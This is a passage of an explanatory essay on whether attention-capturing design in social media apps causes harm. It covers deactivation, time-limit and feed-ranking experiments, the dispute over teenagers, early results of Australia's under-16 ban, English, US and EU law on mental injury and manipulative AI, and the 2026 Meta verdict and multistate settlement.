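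People were paid $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the apps over three weeks, and they reduced it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is a sign of habit, since using the apps less now seems to make people want to use them less later.

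The tool let people set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Using it was optional, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who is happy with how long they spend on an app has no reason to give up money for a tool that limits it.

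Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no problems with self-control. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. If they removed people's self-control problems completely, those problems directly cause 22 minutes of use. If the limits removed only some of them, the true figure is higher.
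2. The payment experiment shows how strongly today's use feeds tomorrow's.
3. Someone without self-control problems would use the apps less today, so they would want them less tomorrow and use them less again, until their use settled at a lower level.
4. According to the model, that level is 48 minutes a day below where people started, which is 31 per cent of their use.

More than half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the model's account of habit. The researchers did not observe a fall that large in the group with limits. The third step implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks. If anything, it shrank slightly, though fading motivation may have hidden any growth. In the estimate's favour, most of the other assumptions the researchers tried gave larger figures. The estimate is also an average, and people varied widely. Self-control problems accounted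 for less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The figure can't be read as the share of use that attention-capturing design causes. People also overconsume things that have no such design, like crisps, and the six apps included web browsers, which have no feed of their own. But the tool changed the design of people's phones without removing any posts, so it provides better evidence about design than a deactivation trial does. It shows that people use apps less when they can choose a stopping point in advance, even if the content stays the same, but it can't show whether autoplay or anything else about the apps had made stopping hard.

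Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, but the people who got the payment reported that they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. This fits Williams's argument better than the claim that feeds make people miserable. But these were self-reports, made while people were using the apps less, so we can't tell whether the apps had done any lasting damage.

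Unwanted use can also harm people in one respect without leaving them worse off overall. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users a total of about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

### Ranked feeds and what they show

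Trials that switch off a platform's ranking system look more like tests of design, but they also change which posts users see. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months. If they had, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the order of the posts, the posts themselves or the time saved.

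*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter. X's ranked feed, as the University of St.Gallen explains, reorders posts and adds some from accounts that the user doesn't follow. The researchers switched it on for some people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for some who had been using the ranked one. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers switched it off. So a design feature can change what people see even after it has been removed. An experimenter who tested the same people first with ranking and then without it would have to allow for this.

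Other researchers have kept the design and changed which posts people see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. It tested five alternatives to the usual ranking, including one that moved compassionate and curious posts up the feed and another that added news from reliable sources. Participants could scroll as far as before, and the time they spent on each platform changed by less than half a minute a day.

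Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being. The Decoder reports that in an earlier study of 1,256 X users, people also felt less hostile after researchers filtered angry partisan posts out of their feeds.

These studies come close to measuring the effect of content alone, but only for a narrow range of content, which did not include the diet tips or the street fights. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones. The result on well-being therefore doesn't show that content makes no difference to how people feel.

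### Changing one feature at a time

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a design feature is to change it and keep everything else the same. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed people screenshots of popular Reddit posts, varying each post's position and the engagement figures beside it. Using screenshots let them hold the content fixed, which a live feed doesn't allow. But the experiment examined which posts people notice and what they think of them. Nobody used the altered feed for weeks, so it can't show whether ranking leaves anyone worse off.

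Notifications are easier to study in daily life, because a phone can deliver the same messages at different times. In a two-week experiment published in 2019 by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, people who received their notifications in three batches a day reported better moods and more control over their phones than people whose notifications arrived as usual. A third group, which received no notifications, got few of these benefits and felt more anxious. This is some of the best evidence that design can affect how people feel even when the content stays the same. It also suggests that switching a feature off, though simplest, isn't always the best remedy.

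Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users. With autoplay off, people watched less per sitting and per day, although they could choose from the same films and series. So autoplay prolongs viewing, but this result doesn't show whether it harms viewers. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would be glad to have it. To test autoplay, researchers could ask people on Sunday whether they want it for the coming week, then compare their answers with what they do at midnight on Wednesday. This would show whether autoplay works against people's own plans, but not whether it causes harm they don't foresee, such as a gradual loss of concentration.

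In a 2020 experiment, the same team varied how easily people could override a time limit on their phones. Some could override it at once, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. The researchers are still analysing the differences. If a two-minute wait is enough to make people put the phone down, that would suggest the temptation is brief and small design changes matter a great deal.

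An effect on well-being will be harder to detect because it is probably very small. Leaving Facebook entirely improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and removing autoplay alone would presumably do less. By the usual standards, researchers need about 8,700 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 between two equal groups. Detecting an interaction of that size in a two-by-two trial takes about 35,000 people, four times as many.

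Few university researchers could recruit that many people without a platform's help. The companies could do it easily because they already test new features by giving different versions to different users. They could also follow people long enough to answer Williams's main question, whether a particular feature leaves people less able to direct their attention after they stop using the app. None of the experiments described here tested that. Allcott and colleagues want platforms to share more data with independent researchers, through voluntary partnerships or legal requirements.

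### The dispute over young people

Other psychologists have strongly disputed Haidt's claim that smartphones and social media have damaged a generation. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Candice Odgers, reviewing *The Anxious Generation* in 2024, argued that young people who already have mental-health problems may use social media more, or differently, because of those problems. The same year, Christopher Ferguson pooled the results of experiments and could not distinguish their average effect from zero.

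The sceptics are right that the average effects measured so far are small. Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook. Even the small effects may be partly due to expectation, since people who give up Facebook know they have and may say they feel better because they think they should.

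But a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that six people in a hundred felt better by a full standard deviation and the rest felt no different. Evidence for the second pattern is mixed. In the 2018 trial, leaving Facebook helped people more if they had been in a worse emotional state beforehand. The larger trial did not confirm this, and heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light ones. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

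Correlations don't settle the matter for either side. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions. If that is typical, parents can conclude little from either Orben and Przybylski's small correlation or the larger ones in some other studies. Experiments are more trustworthy, but the deactivation and time-limit trials enrolled only adults. Teenagers may find it harder to stop scrolling and may also gain more from contact with friends.

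Part of the dispute is about the word "addiction". Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks the word may fit a small number of people whose use seriously impairs their lives and who can't stop, but is wrong for the vast majority of users. Nesi also argues that applying it to everyone weakens the case against the companies, because it directs attention to diagnosing individuals instead of fixing the design.

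Economists use the word "addiction" differently. Allcott and colleagues define it as a combination of habit and poor self-control, which they treat as a matter of degree. Their 31 per cent is a share of the time people spend on the apps, so it doesn't mean that 31 per cent of users are ill. In their survey, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one of the milder signs of addiction, such as checking their phone as soon as they woke up, and 41 per cent had at least one of the more severe ones. The number of people counted as addicted therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and the milder signs are too common to be much use for identifying those who need help.

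### Early results from Australia

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Most of the teenagers affected have so far carried on much as before, so the restrictions have not yet provided the missing evidence about them. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the restrictions and again about three months later. According to its report *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age.

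Two smaller studies also suggest that Australia's ban has had little early effect on teenagers' social media use. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 105 had kept or created at least one account, and they spent about as long on social media each day as a similar group had in 2024.

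eSafety found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or well-being. It would be wrong to treat this as evidence that the platforms are harmless. Suppose that leaving them improves a child's well-being by 0.11 standard deviations, as leaving Instagram seemed to do for young women. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by about four in a hundred, so average well-being would rise by only about 0.005 standard deviations, and a survey of 803 children has no hope of detecting that. An improvement would have been hard to interpret too, because there was no comparison group and the two surveys took place at different points in the school year.

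The restrictions have one advantage over the trials because they apply to a whole age group at once. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right that people stay partly because everyone else does, such changes could eventually make leaving easier.

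The law may also separate design from content by accident, because it restricts accounts but not viewing. A child without an account can still watch YouTube, usually with less personalised suggestions and without notifications about new videos. Some children may therefore have kept most of the content but lost part of the attention-capturing design. eSafety may later compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them. The second group may be younger or have stricter parents, so the comparison will be less reliable than a randomised trial, but it could provide some of the first evidence on how design affects children.

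## How law decides when mental injury counts

English courts accepted more than a century ago that words can injure someone without physical contact. Since then, judges have mostly argued about which of these injuries deserve compensation, and legislators about which messages and products to prohibit. Their tests set the limits of compensation and prohibition but don't define where harm begins, though the two are easy to confuse.

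### A practical joke in 1897

In the 1890s a man called Downton, as a joke, falsely told Mrs Wilkinson, a London publican's wife, that her husband had broken both legs in an accident and that she should fetch him home in a cab with two pillows. She went into shock, vomited and was ill for weeks, although she had been healthy and had shown no sign of being unusually nervous.

In the Queen's Bench Division case *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), Mrs Wilkinson and her husband won 1s 10½d for railway fares and £100, mostly for her illness. The claim for the fares was straightforward, because a liar must compensate people for what they lose by acting on the lie, and Mrs Wilkinson had sent people to Leytonstone to collect her husband. Her illness was different because it came from hearing the news, not from anything she decided to do about it.

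Mr Justice Wright therefore needed another basis for the £100. He held that Downton had wilfully done something "calculated to cause physical harm", which then meant likely to cause it, and had infringed Mrs Wilkinson's "legal right to personal safety". Downton hadn't wanted to make her ill, but Wright treated him as having intended such an obvious result. Wright gave the example of someone falsely telling a dangerously ill man that his doctor had given him a day to live. If the shock killed the man, Wright thought, the liar might be guilty of criminal homicide.

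Nine years earlier, judges had taken the opposite view of fright. A gatekeeper let a woman onto a level crossing as a train approached. The train narrowly missed her, and she fell ill from the shock, but she lost her case because nothing had struck her. The UK Supreme Court's *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024) recounts how later courts abandoned this reasoning. In 1901 a court allowed a claim by a pregnant woman who became seriously ill after a horse-drawn van crashed into the pub where she was serving. In 1943 Lord Macmillan dismissed the demand for physical impact as a "crude view" and said that people may sue for "injury by shock sustained through the medium of the eye or the ear".

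### A father's memoir

Wilkinson's case involved a lie, whereas a dispute more than a century later involved a memoir. In *Instrumental*, the pianist James Rhodes described being raped as a small boy by a boxing coach, his later self-harm and time in psychiatric hospitals, and how music kept him alive. His former wife wanted some passages removed to protect their son, who had Asperger's syndrome and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A psychologist reported that the boy was likely to suffer severe distress and psychological harm if he came across the material. The parents had also agreed when they divorced to do their best to shield him from damaging information about their past.

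The mother sued in her son's name, and the Court of Appeal temporarily banned Rhodes from publishing the "graphic" passages. The UK Supreme Court lifted the ban in *Rhodes v OPO & Anor* (2015) and restated the rule from Wilkinson's case. A claimant has to show that the defendant aimed words or conduct at them without justification, intended to cause at least severe distress, and caused physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

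Rhodes had written for the public, so the justices would not judge his book only by its likely effect on his son. They held that "the right to report the truth is justification in itself", although people may still have a duty to keep some information private. They found it hard to imagine liability for words that were not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive. There was also no reason to think that Rhodes intended to distress his son. These reasons did not depend on whether reading the book would hurt the boy.

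The justices also ruled that courts may no longer presume that people intend the likely results of what they say. A court may still infer from the facts that someone did intend to cause distress. Lord Neuberger, one of the justices, thought Downton would lose even under the stricter rule, because the purpose of his joke was to upset Mrs Wilkinson.

### Illness and intention

The three main ways of claiming for mental injury discussed here are the tort (civil wrong) in Rhodes's case, an English claim by someone who sees a loved one in an accident, and the American tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

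| | Intended harm, England | Witness to an accident, England | Intentional infliction, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness | Physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness | Severe emotional distress |
| State of mind | Intention to cause at least severe distress | Carelessness is enough | Intention or recklessness |
| Conduct | Unjustified words or acts aimed at the claimant | An accident that kills, injures or endangers a loved one | Extreme and outrageous conduct |
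| Closeness | The claimant must be a target | The claimant must perceive the accident or its immediate aftermath | Usually no further test if the claimant was the target |

The phrase "recognisable psychiatric illness" came from an expert witness in a 1970 case about a woman who had seen a car plough into her family's roadside picnic, killing her husband. Lord Denning adopted it in ruling that she could recover damages for her illness but not for her grief. Judges have since justified the rule by saying that grief and distress are a normal part of life but psychiatric illness is not. The rule also limits the number of claims and gives courts something doctors can testify about.

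If the law requires a psychiatric diagnosis, the injuries it recognizes can change when psychiatrists revise their diagnoses. In 2022 the American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its diagnostic manual, so some long and disabling grief can now be diagnosed as a disorder. If Haslam is right that psychology's concepts of harm have widened, a rule that relies on diagnoses may widen too. Such a rule can also exclude people who suffer badly without fitting any diagnosis. In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court dropped the diagnosis requirement for negligence claims and asked instead whether a mental disturbance was serious and prolonged.

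Lord Neuberger doubted that the rule made sense when someone caused distress on purpose. If the intention to cause significant distress is what makes the act wrong, it is odd to refuse compensation to a victim who suffered that distress. Courts already consider hurt feelings when awarding damages for assault or defamation. The other justices kept the rule, but nobody in the case had asked them to remove it.

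They gave two examples to explain why intention is needed. A kidnapper who demands a ransom means to terrify the hostage's family, so he should be liable if the fear makes someone ill, even if he never considered that it might. But someone who insults a neighbour during a quarrel, meaning only to annoy them, should not be liable if the neighbour unexpectedly becomes severely distressed and then ill.

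The justices held that recklessness, roughly knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, was not enough for liability. One reason was that the word is hard to define. Lord Neuberger also didn't want the law "sticking its nose into human discourse" more than necessary. Excluding recklessness protects people who quarrel or publish upsetting books, but it also protects someone who knows a message may terrify its reader and sends it for some other purpose.

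### Closeness to the event

Witnesses face different tests because the defendant's carelessness usually threatened somebody else. In 1982 the House of Lords allowed a claim by Mrs McLoughlin, whose family had been in a road accident while she was at home. She reached the hospital about two hours later, learned that one daughter was dead and saw the rest of the family still covered in oil and mud. But people who are only told about an accident can't claim. Relatives who watched the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster on television couldn't claim either, partly because the broadcast did not show recognisable individuals suffering. Under these tests, someone who became ill after watching hours of coverage of the Boston Marathon bombings would have no claim as a witness in England, even if the coverage caused the illness.

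In Paul's case, a man collapsed from a heart attack while shopping with his daughters, aged nine and twelve. They saw him hit his head on the pavement and watched paramedics try to revive him. They said that a hospital had negligently failed to find his heart disease fourteen months earlier, and that what they saw had made them mentally ill. The court heard their case with two others, in which parents had seen a daughter die or found her shortly after her death.

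The UK Supreme Court rejected all three claims by six votes to one. It held that a witness can claim only if the loved one was in an accident. It defined an accident as an unexpected and unintended event that causes injury, or a risk of injury, "by violent external means". A car crash qualifies, but a heart attack caused by untreated disease does not.

The majority reasoned that an accident happens at a definite time and place, so courts can usually tell who was there, while an illness may last for weeks. A mother who sees a car heading for her and her child could hardly say which of them she was afraid for, so the majority thought it would be arbitrary to compensate only her fear for herself. In its view, doctors take responsibility for their patients' health, not for what relatives see. It also worried that fear of lawsuits might influence whether hospitals let families stay with dying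 patients.

Lord Burrows, who dissented, thought the death itself should count as the event. He had led a Law Commission project that in 1998 advised Parliament to keep the requirement of a close tie and drop the tests of distance and direct perception. In *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court*, Leitch argues that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the idea is less clear than the majority believed.

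Two cases in 2026 show how strict the rule is. In March the High Court struck out a claim by a father who had witnessed the allegedly negligent handling of his wife's labour and the birth of their son. Smith (2026), in *The application of Paul*, says this appears to be the first reported decision on such a claim since Paul's case.

In the second case, BJS, a 16-year-old patient left a psychiatric ward, climbed over a wall and fell onto concrete in front of his mother. According to Rogerson (2026), in *Secondary victims*, the judge found that what she saw had caused her a psychiatric injury, and that she met every test except the requirement of an accident. The fall did not count as an accident because her son, although very ill, had acted deliberately, so nothing external had caused it. Rogerson asks whether someone so unwell could have made a deliberate decision. It is also hard to see why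 the boy's own act should defeat his mother's claim when the hospital trusts had agreed to accept 70 per cent of the liability for his injuries.

### Outrageous conduct and free speech in America

American courts do not require a psychiatric illness for intentional infliction of emotional distress and rely more on the character of the conduct. Most states have adopted a definition that makes a person liable for intentionally or recklessly causing someone severe emotional distress by "extreme and outrageous conduct". The commentary on its current version, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in Rhodes's case, explains that legitimate acts such as dismissing an employee often cause distress, and that requiring outrageous conduct confines the tort to "a very small slice of human behaviour".

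The outrageousness test is a problem when the conduct is speech about public affairs. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to recall having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the parody as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures can't recover for distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. The court said outrageousness "has an inherent subjectiveness about it", so jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked.

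Unlike Falwell, who was famous and could answer his critics in public, Albert Snyder was a private citizen. His son, a marine, had died in Iraq, and members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They stood where the police had told them to, on public land about a thousand feet from the church where the funeral was held. Snyder saw only the tops of the signs on the way to the funeral and learned what was written on them from the television news that night. Experts testified that the episode had left him severely depressed and worsened his diabetes. A jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge reduced to $5 million.

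In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled for the church by eight votes to one because the protest was peaceful, took place on public land and concerned public issues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that speech can "inflict great pain", as it had here, and that the country had chosen to protect it anyway. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he thought a private family should not have to endure such an attack for the sake of public debate.

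Both decisions limit what a state may do about distress, but neither shows that the distress was unreal or that something other than the speech caused it. They therefore give less support than they may seem to for the rhyme about sticks and stones that Scalia recited. The protection is also narrower than the rhyme suggests, since the court in Snyder's case stressed that it was dealing with speech on matters of public concern, a description that doesn't fit threats sent to a former partner.

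### "Physical or psychological harm"

Legislators can define harm in advance instead of leaving it to judges. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to manage the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 234* (2023) defines "harm" as "physical or psychological harm". This definition treats mental and physical harm equally, but doesn't define psychological harm or require an illness. It doesn't apply to the Act's new criminal offences, which have their own tests.

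One of these offences, in section 179 of the Act (*Part 10 Communications offences*), is sending information that the sender knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse and with the intention of causing "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it. Antoniou, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, reports that the offence came into force on 31 January 2024. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, according to the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

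The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) points out that the Act doesn't define "non-trivial" harm, and that the offence doesn't require anyone to suffer it. This is the opposite of Mrs Wilkinson's case, where she had to prove that she had been ill but not that Downton had wanted her to be. If Downton texted his joke today and she laughed it off, he could still be guilty, provided he had intended more than a trivial upset. The wording doesn't make clear whether ten minutes of panic about a husband's broken legs would be trivial.

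The offence makes more sense as a way to prevent harm than as a definition of it, much as the law can punish attempted poisoning when the victim is never poisoned. But because the threshold is undefined, police and prosecutors have considerable discretion. The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against such laws, has counted 23 prosecutions for false communications and hundreds for threatening ones, though these totals don't show how many cases involved a serious intention to hurt anyone.

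### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has a higher threshold for AI systems. Article 5 of its AI Act, the relevant part of which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans a system if it meets all these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
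3. This causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

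The European Commission issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Under them, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Minor effects may become significant as they accumulate. One of the guidelines' examples is a game that uses AI to tailor unpredictable rewards to each child and so encourages compulsive play. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

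Unlike the tort in Rhodes's case, the ban doesn't require an intention to hurt anyone. A company that only wanted people to keep watching could still break it. The fourth condition excludes some of the wrongs that defenders of mental integrity care about most. A system that secretly changed someone's decisions and left them better off would not break the ban, although Douglas could say it had wronged them.

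The third condition applies a version of the counterfactual test to the decision instead of to well-being, so the ban depends on whether the harm results from a decision. Mrs Wilkinson's railway fares would meet this condition because the lie led her to spend the money, but her shock would not, because she didn't choose it. The ban would therefore more clearly cover a chatbot that manipulated someone into a ruinous investment than one that only terrified them.

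### The three cases in court

A doctor who gives a true diagnosis is unlikely to be liable under any of these rules, even if the patient develops severe depression. The information is true, the doctor has a good reason to give it and does not intend to cause distress, and telling a patient about their illness is unlikely to count as outrageous. A doctor who carelessly gives a healthy patient a false diagnosis is more likely to be liable, because doctors owe their patients a duty of care that covers psychiatric injury. The patient might have a claim in negligence without showing that the doctor meant harm.

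Someone who sends one person abusive messages for months has no justification and presumably means to cause severe distress. If the recipient develops a psychiatric illness, a claim under the English tort should succeed, at least where the messages are threatening. The justices in Rhodes's case left open whether merely abusive words would be enough. In the United States, a persistent campaign of threats would probably count as outrageous.

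The recipient who dreads the phone for half a year but never becomes ill can't use the English tort. But the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 makes harassment both a crime and a ground for a civil claim, and allows damages for anxiety. It requires a course of conduct, such as months of cruel messages rather than a single one. The Online Safety Act also makes it a crime to send a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry it out or, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes, is reckless about causing that fear.

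Claims over the video feed would mostly fail these tests. A claim for intended distress would probably fail because the company wants users to keep watching, not to suffer. The user has not witnessed an accident, and sleeping four hours is not a psychiatric illness, though chronic insomnia might be. Showing someone harmless videos is not a crime, even if they watch until three in the morning. People who sue over such products therefore usually argue that the design is defective or negligent, which raises separate questions about platforms' immunity for what users post.

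Article 5 of the AI Act is a closer fit, but a regulator would face several obstacles. Autoplay and endless scrolling don't need AI, so the ban would be more relevant to the ranking system. The regulator would have to show that the ranking was manipulative, not just good at finding videos people like. A court would also have to treat staying on the app as a decision the user would not otherwise have made. The company could answer, as in Leo's case, that the user would have stayed up with a rival app. One bad night would hardly be significant harm, though a year of lost sleep might be, particularly for a child.

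### Uncompensated or unharmed

Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in Paul's case, a mother who sees her child die in a road accident can claim for the illness this causes, but a mother who learns of the death by telephone cannot, even though she may become just as ill. The majority justified this distinction by the need to limit claims and keep the rules reasonably clear. It expressly denied relying on any theory that an illness caused by direct perception is "more inherently worthy of compensation".

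Courts also consider fairness between claimants. Police officers who became ill after working at the Hillsborough disaster lost their case in 1998, partly because the House of Lords thought the public would find it unacceptable to compensate them when bereaved relatives had received nothing. That may be a good reason to refuse compensation, but it has no bearing on whether the officers were ill.

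The same limits apply to physical injuries caused in the same way, so they don't show that the law takes mental injury less seriously. In a 1925 case, a mother died of a haemorrhage after being frightened for her children's safety, and the court applied the principles it would have applied to a mental illness. The general rule is that nobody can claim for the psychological, physical or financial effects on them of another person's death or injury. The law makes an exception for accidents, and it is this exception that needs explaining.

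Other legal requirements relate more to the nature of the harm or the wrong. Requiring a psychiatric illness comes fairly close to the needs-based account, since illnesses often impair what people can do. Requiring intention and a lack of justification helps to separate wronging a listener from merely upsetting them, a distinction that Feinberg's definition of harm also requires. But the 1997 Act allows compensation for anxiety without an illness, and American courts accept severe distress, so even the illness rule is a choice about which injuries to compensate.

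In BJS, the mother lost her claim even though the judge accepted that seeing her son fall had made her ill. Similarly, a company may defeat a claim over its feed because the user's injury falls outside the legal rules, even if the feed caused it. A conviction for sending a false message does not prove that anyone was injured, because the offence can be complete before anyone has read the message.

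## Can courts treat design separately from speech?

In the United States, a lawsuit over a feed often depends on whether it challenges the app's design or the posts users see. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A girl who develops an eating disorder after watching other users' dieting videos therefore generally can't sue the platform for carrying them. The First Amendment also protects editorial choices, such as which letters a newspaper prints, and platforms argue that they make similar choices when they select posts for a feed.

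Product law is stricter. A company that sells a ladder with a weak rung is usually liable to anyone who falls off it, even if the company made the ladder carefully. If a plaintiff persuades a court that autoplay is more like the rung than the letters page, both of the platform's main defences become much weaker.

### Mushrooms, speeding cars and feeds

In the 1980s two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, arguing that a book containing false information is a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the claim because ideas are not products. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to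 use one. They also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

The same court considered an app's design in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat, which had a filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The court let the parents sue for negligent design because Snap's duty to make a reasonably safe product did not come from its role as a publisher. Snap could have removed the filter without changing users' photos.

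The US Supreme Court's main decision on feeds and the First Amendment is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that a platform is engaged in expression when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, such as by keeping hate speech out of its feed. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to algorithms that respond only to how users behave, such as one that ranks videos by how long a user will probably watch them.

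Two months later, an appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who accidentally hanged herself. The judges in *Anderson v. TikTok* reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, they are not information from someone else, so Section 230 does not protect them.

This puts companies in an awkward position, because they invoke Section 230 by stressing that the posts belong to other people and the First Amendment by stressing that the feed is their own work. Both can be true, as when an editor chooses the order of other people's poems in an anthology. But if someone complains about the order, the editor can't answer that other people wrote the poems.

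### The Los Angeles verdict and the settlement

The first jury verdicts on these questions came in March 2026. Jurors in Los Angeles returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, over the damage their platforms had done to a young woman's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. She says she became addicted to the platforms in childhood. Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

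On 9 June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. The appeal still appears to be pending in early December.

A much larger case ended before any verdict when Meta settled on 26 August with a coalition of attorneys general, who accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of misleading the public about the risks. Reports differ on how many states took part because they count different things. Twenty-nine states were suing together in a federal trial in Oakland, which was in its second week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The settlement covers 51 jurisdictions, made up of 47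 states, Washington D.C., Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general, probably because it includes Texas, which made a separate agreement.

The sums differ for similar reasons. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if its rivals adopt comparable protections, for a total of $17.1 billion. The Texas agreement could bring that to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The institute explains that Meta would owe the extra $5 billion only if Google and TikTok each made three of the same changes and paid about $5.3 billion themselves. The $17.1 billion is less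 than 9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS gives as $201 billion.

The main changes for users under 18 are:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on using the apps at night
- muted notifications during school hours
- no display of the number of likes
- new controls for parents

*Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (Zahn, Katersky and colleagues, 2026) describes the time limit and the change to likes, and Meta announced the other changes. In *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomes the changes but complains that key features for maximising engagement stay on by default.

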